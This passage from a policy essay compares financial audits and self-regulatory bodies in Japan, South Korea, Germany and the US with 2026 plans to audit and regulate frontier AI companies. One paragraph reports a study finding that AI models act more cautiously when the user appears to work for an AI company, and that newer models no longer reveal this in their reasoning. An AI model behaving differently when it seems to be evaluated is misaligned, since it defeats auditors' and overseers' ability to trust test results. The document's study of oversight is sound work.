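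The two levels recommended for now would probably not catch a company that set out to deceive its auditor, as FTX and Wirecard did. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, much as EY accepted the trustee's documents. AAL-2 is better suited to catching carelessness and companies that show outsiders only their best test results. Those problems may be more common at AI companies than deliberate deception. AAL-2 would also have been enough to raise questions about Alameda, which Bankman-Fried openly owned.

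METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its staff see more than AAL-1 requires, but its November assessment covered one kind of risk, while AAL-2 requires evidence from across the company.

Under the proposal, auditors should also disclose their financial ties, and people should wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company in either direction. Standard contract terms should keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, working to government-approved standards, should be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also calls for urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they examine, which is the closest it comes to the central pool in Gujarat.

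The paper's explanation of past failures is less convincing. It cites Enron and Wirecard as cases where auditors got most of their revenue from a few large clients. But Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and EY did not depend on Wirecard either. The pressure was more likely on particular partners and offices. If so, capping each client's share of an auditor's income at, say, a tenth would not have prevented either scandal.

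Some of the coauthors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work and influence if companies adopted the plan. That is no reason to dismiss it, since the people who have tried to evaluate these companies know best what information they lacked.

### The Accord's auditor clause

The White House Accord requires each signatory to use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and the six companies have agreed to hire one by December 31. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from the accreditation rules she favors, but she describes the gap accurately.

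The table compares the arrangement with the audits described above.

| | Wirecard | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The company | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who paid? | The company | The plant | A central pool | The company, presumably |
| Who checked the auditor's work? | A public regulator, years later | Hardly anyone | A separate team, on a random sample | Nobody so far |
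| Who received the report? | The public | The pollution regulator | The pollution regulator | A committee of the company's board |

On the first three points, the Accord is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the new one. On the fourth it falls short of both, since even under the old system, reports went to a regulator. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Accord, because a board committee of independent directors is better than the managers alone, and a company may choose to publish more than the Accord calls for.

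The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but their minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until the end of January. So a company may sign a contract with an auditor before it has decided what standards the auditor will measure it against. The two would then have to negotiate the scope of the work, and the company can influence the result by asking for a narrower audit. The audits also have no deadline, so a company's first one could still be under way a year from now.

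The phrase "auditors or evaluators" also covers two different professions. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and weigh evidence. Few organizations can do both. The American accountants' institute and an AI insurance company called AIUC have begun offering a product that combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

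Two of the six companies have made announcements they link to the Accord. Anthropic named METR, the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with others. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not seem to have named anyone yet.

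In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic by giving evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI now presents the narrower agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, which they may well do. If they do, the Accord has given OpenAI an easier standard to point to than Altman's pledge.

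Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a test case for this rule. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Anthropic's models to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so it does not depend on Anthropic. But it would lose business if its evaluation gave customers a reason to avoid the models. Because of the Enron scandal, American law restricts auditors of public companies from combining similar roles.

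### Why the companies limit access

Companies have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security institute, sets out both the case for third-party access and the security threats it creates. A spy could bribe or hack anyone with access to a model's weights, so each additional person with access adds to the risk.

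This is a reason to be careful about how outsiders get access, but it doesn't justify keeping them out. AI companies already trust thousands of employees, and six evaluators using company laptops add little to the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also propose using AI to summarize documents that are too sensitive to hand over.

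Trade secrets are harder to deal with, especially when the same evaluator works for competitors. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could learn things at one that would be very valuable to the other. The big accounting firms have the same problem when they audit rival banks, so they use separate teams that aren't allowed to share what they learn. METR is far smaller and would find it difficult to keep its experts apart.

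A company can also use secrecy to hide bad news. Amodei has said Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Edwards told Krywko redactions would still be "a political and commercial question". A third party trusted by both sides could easily test who is right by reading the redacted passages and reporting whether each one contained a secret. Judges sometimes do this in lawsuits when one side refuses to hand over documents.

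There is also a shortage of qualified auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' own association, says that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. Chiodo thinks that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. By that measure, hardly anyone could audit a frontier company today, and the companies offer the same experts far larger salaries.

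Even a skilled evaluator faces a difficulty that the pollution auditors did not, because a model may behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. A plant's managers may clean up before a visit, but a chimney's emissions don't depend on who measures them. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models adjust their behavior to who the user appears to be. They tended to be more cautious with someone who appeared to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, according to Krywko's account. But older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, and newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behavior harder to spot.

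In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes to require both audits and embedded evaluators by law. Public money or a levy on the companies could then pay for them, and evaluators might be able to offer better salaries, easing the shortage. Assigning evaluators to companies at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, because with six companies and a handful of evaluators, the draw would often repeat existing pairs. Back-checks require no new law, only a second team. For example, OpenAI's four assessors could each repeat a random sample of another's tests if their contracts let them compare results.

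## Self-regulatory bodies in Japan, South Korea and Germany

A second team can repeat an auditor's tests, but someone has to send that team and act on what it finds. In finance, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) such as FINRA often does this. Japan, South Korea and Germany each built a different kind of SRO, and each body had to deal with at least one large failure.

The Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association (JVCEA) writes rules for crypto exchanges and has official recognition from the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator. South Korea's Digital Asset eXchange Alliance (DAXA) is a voluntary pact among five exchanges. Germany's Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel was a private body that examined the accounts of listed companies, including Wirecard, until the end of 2021.

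| | JVCEA, Japan | DAXA, South Korea | Enforcement Panel, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 firms in June 2025 | The five exchanges that trade crypto for won | Business and professional associations |
| Legal basis | Recognition under the payments law (2018) and the securities law (2020) | None; an agreement among the exchanges | Recognition under a 2004 law |
| Staff | 31 | A small secretariat | About 15 examiners |
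| Inspection powers | Monitors and audits its members | None in law | Could examine accounts if the company cooperated |
| Sanctions | Reprimands, fines, suspension, expulsion | Joint removal of tokens from trading | None of its own; BaFin could make a company publish its errors |
| Public supervisor | FSA | Mainly for money laundering until July 2024; broader since | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |

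### Japan's exchange association

Japan already licensed crypto exchanges when hackers robbed Coincheck in January 2018, but Coincheck was operating without a license while the FSA considered its application. The industry had two rival associations, neither with official powers. On March 1 the 16 licensed exchanges agreed to form a single association, the JVCEA, and by late April all of them had joined. The FSA recognized it in October, according to *協会自主規制活動の概要* (2025), the JVCEA's overview of its work.

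Recognition gave the association leverage over its members. Japanese law lets the FSA reject an exchange that neither belongs to the association nor has equivalent rules of its own. Catenaa (2026) describes membership as voluntary in law but close to mandatory in practice. Expulsion would therefore hurt a Japanese exchange far more than it would have hurt a member of ADAM, the American association that FTX joined.

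On some subjects the association acted before parliament did. In June 2019, almost a year before a stricter law took effect, the FSA told the association that its rules already largely covered two of the law's subjects: how many coins an exchange may keep online and how much customers may borrow to trade. But the association let customers trade with up to four times their deposit, while the government settled on a limit of two times.

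The association also screens new coins. *Technical Note on Regulation and Supervision of Fintech* (Cuervo, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, explains that an exchange that wants to list a coin must describe its design, uses, technology and risks, and the association then decides whether the listing is acceptable. Once at least three exchanges sell a coin, it can go on a "green list", and other exchanges may then add it without a full review. The criteria come from the association's own rules, not the payments law, according to *Fintech 2026* (Kawai, Aoki and colleagues, 2026).

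Between 2020 and the autumn of 2025, the association approved 105 coins and did not approve about a fifth of candidates, according to bitbank's *金融審議会、第3回「暗号資産制度に関するWG」を開催*. The association did much more than the Crypto Rating Council in the United States, whose members could keep selling a coin with a bad score.

The screening still missed many problems. The Financial System Council's *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025), written for the Japanese government, says that the documents describing new coins are often unclear or do not match the underlying code, and that prices fell sharply after some exchanges sold new tokens to the public. The price falls are weaker evidence against the screening than the inaccurate documents, because a legal and technically sound coin can still be a bad investment.

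### Fines that nobody had to pay

The association can reprimand a member, fine it, suspend its membership rights or expel it. Fines are limited to ¥100 million, or ¥500 million (a little over $3 million) for serious violations, but the association can add whatever the member gained by breaking the rules. Cuervo found that by January 2024 the association had not disciplined anyone. The FSA, which has no power to fine exchanges, had taken about 30 formal measures against them since 2017, mostly orders to improve how they ran their business.

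Cuervo notes that Japanese firms traditionally fear a public reprimand at least as much as a fine, which might explain why the association never imposed a fine. But it had not issued any reprimands either. A better defense is that a second punishment adds little when an exchange is already under orders from the FSA. This may be true of the cases the FSA took up, but an association that inspects its own members should also find some smaller violations the FSA missed. Cuervo urged the FSA to make sure the association had "the capacity and willingness" to use its powers.

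By then the FSA had its own complaints about the association. In July 2022 CoinDesk summarized a *Financial Times* investigation based partly on minutes of meetings between the two. The FSA had given the association an "extremely stern warning" at two meetings in 2021. It objected to delays in writing rules against money laundering and said it could not see how the association reached its decisions. It also blamed poor communication between the leadership and members for bad management. The association's staff had formed a union to protect themselves, which the newspaper considered stunning in Japan.

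Masao Yanaga, a member of the association's board, replied that the association lacked resources and that the money-laundering rules depended on international data-sharing agreements that did not yet exist. Both points seem reasonable. Exchanges in one country cannot easily identify the recipient of a transfer if exchanges in another refuse to share data. But the members funded the association, so its lack of resources was partly their choice.

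### How FTX Japan's customers got their money back

FTX bought a licensed Japanese exchange in 2022 and ran it as FTX Japan. When the parent company collapsed that November, FTX Japan's customers did much better than most other FTX customers. They could start withdrawing their money and coins on February 21, 2023. Customers of FTX's main international exchange received their first payments in February 2025, which were based on the low coin prices of November 2022.

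FTX Japan stopped withdrawals on November 8, 2022, because its computer systems depended on the parent company's. Two days later, a regional office working with the FSA ordered it to suspend all business except returning customers' assets, keep its assets in Japan, protect customers' property, and keep customers informed. On November 14, FTX Japan announced that it had enough to repay everyone. By December 1, it could also tell customers that the American bankruptcy freeze did not apply to their assets. It then needed almost three more months to build a way to pay customers without FTX's systems.

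The customers owe this mainly to the law. Japan has required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own since April 2017, a year before the association existed. An outside accountant must check the separation at least once a year, and exchanges must report on it to the FSA every quarter. Since 2020 the law has also required them to keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline. FTX Japan held customers' money in a trust account, kept proper records and stored the coins as required.

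The association played a smaller part. Its early limits on coins kept online may have helped exchanges get used to storing them safely, and it collected monthly trading data from members. But in describing the rescue, Cuervo credits the law and the public authorities and mentions no action by the association.

FTX's international exchange had promised to do the same under ADAM's code. In Japan, the duty came with a yearly outside check and a regulator that could stop money from leaving the country. The comparison is unusually good evidence for a statutory backstop because the same owner was subject to both arrangements at once.

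The comparison is imperfect because FTX had owned the Japanese business for less than a year, and the staff and records came with the purchase. With more time, Bankman-Fried might have found a way around the rules. The law also had a gap, since customers whose money was safe still couldn't get it for 15 weeks. The FSA has since told exchanges to make sure they can repay customers even if their foreign parent company stops operating.

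### The DMM Bitcoin theft and the 2026 reform

In May 2024, hackers stole bitcoin worth about ¥48 billion (roughly $305 million at the time) from DMM Bitcoin, another member of the association. The FSA's *業界団体との意見交換会において金融庁が提起した主な論点* (2025), a summary of a meeting with the association, attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a group linked to North Korea. According to the FBI, one of the hackers posed as a recruiter to trick an employee at the company that supplied DMM's wallet software.

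The FSA asked the association to have its members check their own security again. JVCEA's *事業報告書別冊* (2025) records that the association's security committee discussed how to prevent another theft, worked on new security standards and helped prepare an organization for sharing information about attacks. These measures are sensible, but many members were poorly placed to check themselves because they had only one or two internal auditors, as JVCEA's *「金融機関の内部監査高度化に関する懇談会」説明資料* (2025) reported in March 2025. The association wanted better audits of members' computer systems and tighter control of outside contractors, the weakness the hackers had used.

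It would be harsh to blame an association with about 30 staff for failing to stop state-backed hackers. It had correctly identified the weaknesses, which is the kind of expertise that supporters of self-regulation cite, but it had too few people to make sure that 38 firms fixed them.

DMM Bitcoin's customers lost nothing, because other companies in its group provided about ¥55 billion to replace the coins. The law did not guarantee this, because it required an exchange to hold matching coins of its own only for the customer coins it kept online. DMM Bitcoin later closed and transferred its customers to a competitor.

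The Financial System Council recommended in December 2025 that exchanges set aside money against thefts of offline coins too. It also wanted to turn the association's more general rules into law, leaving the association with those that need frequent changes. FSA's *Overall Framework for Information Provision Regulations* (2026) states that the association itself needs substantial strengthening. The Council's plans for it include:

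- an independent committee or organization to review coins, with help from outside specialists;
- a rule that employees on loan from member firms may not take part in individual reviews;
- a ban on officers and staff trading or holding crypto;
- more staff, paid for by higher membership fees.

The second item would remove a conflict of interest, since an employee on loan from an exchange might otherwise review a coin that the exchange hopes to sell. The proposals do less about discipline. The independent committee would review coins but would not decide whether to punish members, and the members would still pay for everything. The Council instead wanted to give new powers over insider trading and market manipulation to a public body, the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission.

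Japan's parliament passed the reform on July 15, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Japan to recognise cryptocurrency as 'financial assets', NHK says* (2026). It takes effect within a year of its official publication, and the government still has to write many of the detailed rules, according to The Block's *Japan passes key bill recognizing crypto as financial product, lowering tax rate* (2026).

Two weeks before the vote, the association appointed Satoshi Hasuo, the chairman of Coincheck, to lead it. He had also led it from April 2021 to June 2023, according to *Coincheck Chair Returns To Head Japan's Crypto Self-Regulator* (Kim, 2026). Hasuo became Coincheck's president well after the 2018 theft and had no part in it. But even with an independent committee for coins, he now chairs both the regulator and one of the firms it regulates.

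### DAXA and the WEMIX token

South Korea had no comparable law when Terra collapsed in May 2022. Exchanges had to register and report suspicious transactions, but little else protected their customers. The exchanges stopped trading Terra's tokens on different dates, and politicians criticized them for it. In June the five exchanges that let customers trade crypto for won (Upbit, Bithumb, Coinone, Korbit and Gopax) formed DAXA and promised to coordinate.

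DAXA's first big test was WEMIX, a token issued by the Korean game company Wemade. In October 2022 DAXA warned investors that about 318 million tokens were in circulation, although Wemade had disclosed a plan for only 246 million. Wemade blamed misunderstandings and submitted corrections, some of which contained further errors. In November the four DAXA exchanges that traded WEMIX announced that they would remove it, and its price fell by about 70%. A Seoul court refused Wemade's request to block the decision, and trading ended on December 8.

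The exchanges have good reasons to remove tokens jointly. An exchange that removes a popular token alone loses trading fees to its competitors, so each has an incentive to wait for the others. A joint decision also stops the issuer from playing them off against one another. But these exchanges handled nearly all crypto trading in won, and a group of competitors that can shut a company out of a market looks a lot like a cartel. Wemade's chief executive accused Upbit, the largest of them, of abusing its power.

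The agreement lasted ten weeks. On February 16, 2023, Coinone relisted WEMIX, saying that Wemade had fixed the problems. Coinone may have believed this, but it also became the only one of the four to earn fees on the token. DAXA could not stop or fine Coinone. It responded by telling members to wait for a certain period before relisting a token they had removed together. By the end of the year, Gopax and Bithumb were also trading WEMIX.

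Some listing decisions were corrupt. In September 2023 a Seoul court convicted two former Coinone employees of taking bribes to list tokens. Much of the bribery happened before DAXA existed. Prosecutors needed their power to search offices and bank records to prove it, and DAXA had no such power.

South Korea's Act on the Protection of Virtual Asset Users, in force since July 2024, did far more for customers than DAXA had. Exchanges must keep customers' cash at a bank, hold at least 80% of their coins offline, and have insurance or reserves against theft. The law bans market manipulation and insider trading, with prison sentences for serious cases, and lets public authorities inspect exchanges. Japan's Financial System Council cited the law as one reason for Japan to adopt its own ban on insider trading in crypto.

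The Act did not set criteria for listing tokens, so DAXA continued to do so. It wrote common standards with help from the authorities, and exchanges began checking more than 1,300 tokens against them. In early 2025 hackers stole about 8.65 million WEMIX tokens, and Wemade's blockchain business took four days to tell the public. This time the exchanges that still traded WEMIX all removed it on the same day in June, after a court again refused to intervene.

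The Digital Asset Basic Act, a bill introduced that same month, would create a statutory industry association and a committee to assess tokens. This would bring South Korea closer to the Japanese system and settle whether exchanges may make decisions about tokens jointly, a practice they have so far had to defend in court each time.

### Germany's accounting panel

Germany created its panel after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It opened in 2005 and usually examined 80 to 100 companies a year. Listed companies paid for it through a levy, so no company could choose its examiner or withhold a fee. This removed the main conflict of interest ordinary auditors face.

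But the panel could examine only what a company agreed to show it. On paper, BaFin was a well-designed backstop. It could step in with legal powers if the company refused to cooperate or disputed the findings, and it could take over if it had serious doubts about the panel's work.

In February 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported suspected forgeries at Wirecard's Singapore office, BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. The panel gave most of the work to one person and later waited for KPMG's special investigation. It had not finished when Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, 16 months later.

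The panel replied that it was never meant to detect fraud. It could not search offices or demand records from Wirecard's business partners, and it had about 15 examiners for more than 500 companies. This is a fair defense of the examiners, who, like EY, were reviewing documents that came from the people they should have suspected. But an organization that can't investigate fraud should quickly refer suspected fraud to one that can.

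BaFin argued that the law kept it from intervening while the panel was still at work. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the case in November 2020 and criticized both bodies. It found that they disagreed about who was responsible when a company's accounts showed signs of fraud, and that strict secrecy rules made it harder for them to share information.

The panel's president, Edgar Ernst, also had conflicts of interest because he sat on the supervisory boards of several listed companies, including the property company Vonovia. He announced his departure after a parliamentary inquiry into Wirecard drew public attention to these positions. There is no sign that they affected the panel's examination of Wirecard, but it was odd for the head of a body that examined listed companies to hold them.

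The government ended its contract with the panel, and since January 2022 BaFin has done the work alone. A new law lets BaFin search company premises, demand information from third parties such as banks, and tell the public that it is examining a company. The power to question banks would have helped with Wirecard. The law treated BaFin generously, given that it had also failed. The strongest argument for the law is that BaFin can no longer delay acting until another body finishes its examination.

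### Why an industry body goes easy on its members

All three bodies were weak at punishing firms. A model by DeMarzo and colleagues offers an explanation that does not require corruption or fraud. In the model, a self-regulatory organization acts only in its members' interests, and weak enforcement is profitable even for honest members.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A broker has made $1,000 for a customer, who cannot see the result. The broker could hide the profit and keep it. The brokers' association checks a share *p* of all trades, at a cost of $100 per check, which customers pay. If it catches a broker cheating, the broker must return the $1,000 and pay a fine of another $1,000. On average, cheating then earns a broker:

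1,000(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 1,000 − 2,000*p*

The customer has to offer a fee at least this large to keep the broker honest. If the association checks half of all trades, cheating earns nothing on average, and competition can push the fee down to zero. If it checks only a fifth, the fee has to be $600. Rivals can't undercut this, because customers know that a broker charging less would earn more by cheating. So brokers all earn more when their association is lax, even if they compete fiercely on everything else.

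After paying the fee and the cost of the checks, the customer keeps 1,900*p* dollars. Suppose customers would stop trading if they kept less than $300. The association then checks about 16% of trades, just enough to leave each customer with $300.

The example can also include a government that is willing to take over. It knows the business less well, so each check costs it $400. It would check half of all trades and leave customers with $800. To keep the government out, the association has to offer customers the same $800, which means checking about 42% of trades. If the government were less efficient and each check cost it $1,000, customers would get only $500 from it, and the association could keep it out by checking only 26% of trades.

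| Who sets the number of checks | Share checked | Broker's fee | Cost of checks | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers themselves | 50% | $0 | $50 | $950 |
| Association, no government threat | 16% | $684 | $16 | $300 |
| Association, capable government | 42% | $158 | $42 | $800 |
| Association, inefficient government | 26% | $474 | $26 | $500 |

In this example, the government never has to check any trades, and customers do as well as if it had taken over. If the government is capable, customers get most of what they would get from an ideal regulator.

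The model fits how Japan's association wrote rules better than how it enforced them. After the Coincheck theft, when stricter regulation was plainly coming, the exchanges quickly adopted real limits on borrowing, though looser ones than the government wanted. In the model, the SRO does enough to keep the government out, but in Japan the FSA acted about 30 times and the association never did. One likely reason is that the association had little to fear from the FSA disciplining an exchange, since it kept its position and avoided a quarrel with a member that pays its fees.

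Germany resembles the table's row for an inefficient government, at least in the Wirecard case. BaFin had the power to take over from the panel but interpreted that power so narrowly that the panel had no reason to expect it to step in. The comparison is limited because the panel did not belong to the companies it examined. Its small staff and lack of powers explain its failure at least as well as any wish to go easy on those companies.

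Before 2024, South Korea had hardly any public regulator that could have taken over, so the model predicts weak enforcement. DAXA did take tough action against WEMIX, but Wemade was not a member. Coinone, a member, faced few consequences when it went against DAXA's decision. An industry body may find it easier to be strict with outsiders than with the firms that run it. The second removal of WEMIX held for longer. A law was in place by then, but DAXA had also tightened its own rules, so the law may not be the reason.

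The model assumes that the government can see how often the SRO investigates, but in practice this can be the hardest part. The FSA complained in 2021 that it could not follow its association's decisions, and secrecy rules kept BaFin and the panel from sharing what they knew. A regulator that received only summaries from an AI industry body would also struggle to tell whether the body was doing its job.

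Customers can also punish a firm they suspect of wrongdoing by taking their business elsewhere. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, show that investigations by an SRO can displace this punishment and leave customers worse off. A customer who might have left at the first bad rumor may stay if an official-looking body is supposed to be investigating. The body's investigations then have to protect customers at least as well as their own caution would have.

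## Plans for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Most American plans for an AI industry regulator are modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Like Japan's crypto association, FINRA is a private body funded by its members' fees, but it punishes members regularly, which the Japanese association does not. FINRA's strength comes largely from federal law, and the AI companies' latest plan would not include that legal backing.

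### What makes FINRA work

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public has to register with the SEC and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. It pays FINRA fees based mainly on its revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's examiners inspect its books, and FINRA can bar a broker from the industry just for refusing to hand over records. If the examiners find that a firm has overcharged its customers, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

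The SEC also supervises FINRA itself. It reviews FINRA's rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Even with these powers, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud. The fraud ran through an investment advisory business, which FINRA was not responsible for inspecting. The range of activities a regulator covers therefore matters a great deal, just as it mattered that nobody audited Alameda.

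AI companies already have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. An article in Lawfare points out that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Contracts can fix some of this. Members could agree to inspections, give independent directors a majority on the board, and deposit money that they would lose if they broke the rules. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company could leave when the contract expired and keep selling its models.

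A small membership would also make expulsion expensive. If three companies funded the body equally, expelling one would cut its income by a third. FINRA has so many members that losing almost any one of them would have little effect on its income.

### The plans of June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic disable its most capable models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI agreed to limit its next release to partners the government had vetted. Neither case had an established procedure. This gave the companies a commercial reason to want a regulator, because a known test is easier to plan for than a sudden order.

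That month Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would pay for it, a federal department would oversee it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. Professional auditors would check every year whether each company had followed its own safety framework. Once the FARO had adopted common standards, the auditors could check whether companies had followed those instead.

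The auditors would work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", which Google says would protect trade secrets. This is close to the agreed-upon procedures that Mazars performed for Binance, and it would make an undisclosed model or an ignored warning hard to find. Companies could respond to the findings before the report became final, and it would then go to the FARO in confidence. Reporting to the FARO is still better than the arrangement in the White House Accord, under which the auditor reports only to the company's own board.

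Google's list of precedents includes the American Medical Association, which is a poor example. Doctors can choose whether to join the association, and they get their licenses from state boards, which are public bodies.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. He proposes a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

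Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted a majority of independent board members and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He has good reasons to begin with voluntary tests, since the science of testing is immature and a bad compulsory test could block safe models. But he does not say in his essay who would decide that the tests were ready. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that submitted its model the day before release would comply.

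According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. The two plans would differ greatly if the voluntary period lasted for years.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test and how the SEC would supervise it. Thomas observes that the SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances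 to judge whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies then began planning their own body. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a version of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that their talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on September 12.

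By late September the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had no government overseer. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. They changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

The Authority would write rules for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), it would also turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. Deciding who is qualified would be useful even if the Authority had no power to punish, because the Accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define one. The working group had not decided whether the Authority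 would test models itself, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department currently does.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised Trump against the body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the big American labs of forming a cartel. On September 29, five days after the Authority's name became public, Meta signed the Accord, which gives no role to an industry body.

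| Plan | Who would pay | Who would govern | Could it stop a release? | Who would be outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO (June) | Industry | Independent directors and company representatives, under a federal department | Not clearly; at first each company would vouch for its own compliance | Developers without a frontier model |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Mostly industry | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | Not at first; later a model would have to pass | Developers below the frontier |
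| Treasury-backed regulator (July) | Undecided | An independent body reporting to the SEC | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority (September) | The member companies, presumably | Not announced | No announced power to do so | Any company that does not join, which could include Meta |

The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not seem to have opened, and its enforcement powers remain unknown. The Treasury-backed regulator does not seem to exist either. So when the companies hire their auditors under the Accord this month, there will probably be no common body to approve those auditors.

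One existing self-regulatory body, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, has proposed AI safety standards on its own initiative. On December 1, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced the proposals, which call for yearly independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI policies and safeguards. A stock exchange can enforce its listing rules under SEC supervision, which the Authority could not do. But a company that dislikes this exchange's rules can list its shares on a bigger one.

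### Who should pay for the standards

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that a self-regulatory body could help regulate frontier AI. But in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he argues that it must never be the whole system, and worries that policymakers will lock in rules that benefit a few established companies and their investors. The better treatment of FTX's Japanese customers supports his argument against relying on self-regulation alone, though the Wirecard case showed that public oversight can fail too.

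In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare company-funded AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and many bonds with top ratings turned out to be very risky. The three writers say that a majority of public governors helps, but that those governors' interests can shift over time.

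They would therefore split the work into three parts:

1. Neutral money, with nothing from AI companies, would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe and tested.
2. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators' results could be compared.
3. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing a security research organization such as RAND with a civil rights group.

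They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models that a company uses only internally. This would address the main weakness in METR's position by preventing a company from continuing to pay evaluators while quietly shutting them out.

The ban on industry money for standards may be stricter than necessary. Industry money is mainly a problem when a company can threaten to withhold it. US law requires listed companies to pay a fee to support the private board that writes American accounting rules, even when they dislike a new rule. Thomas proposes a similar levy for AI on the firms that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then cut off the regulator's funding by leaving. The levy, like most of his plan, would require legislation.

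Funding also does not determine how a body responds to a bad finding. Thomas expects members to want their rivals investigated, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. This is plausible in AI, where the heads of some companies dislike one another. But Japan's crypto exchanges were rivals too, and their association went years without disciplining anyone. Members have a reason not to demand severe penalties for competitors, since they could later face the same penalties themselves.

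Thomas's better safeguard is to let the government act when the body does not. The government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the body's response was inadequate. It could also punish a member directly, or the body for failing to enforce its rules. Thomas would give the body authority over models that companies use only internally, whereas under Hassabis's plan a release triggers the tests.

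### The constitutional problem

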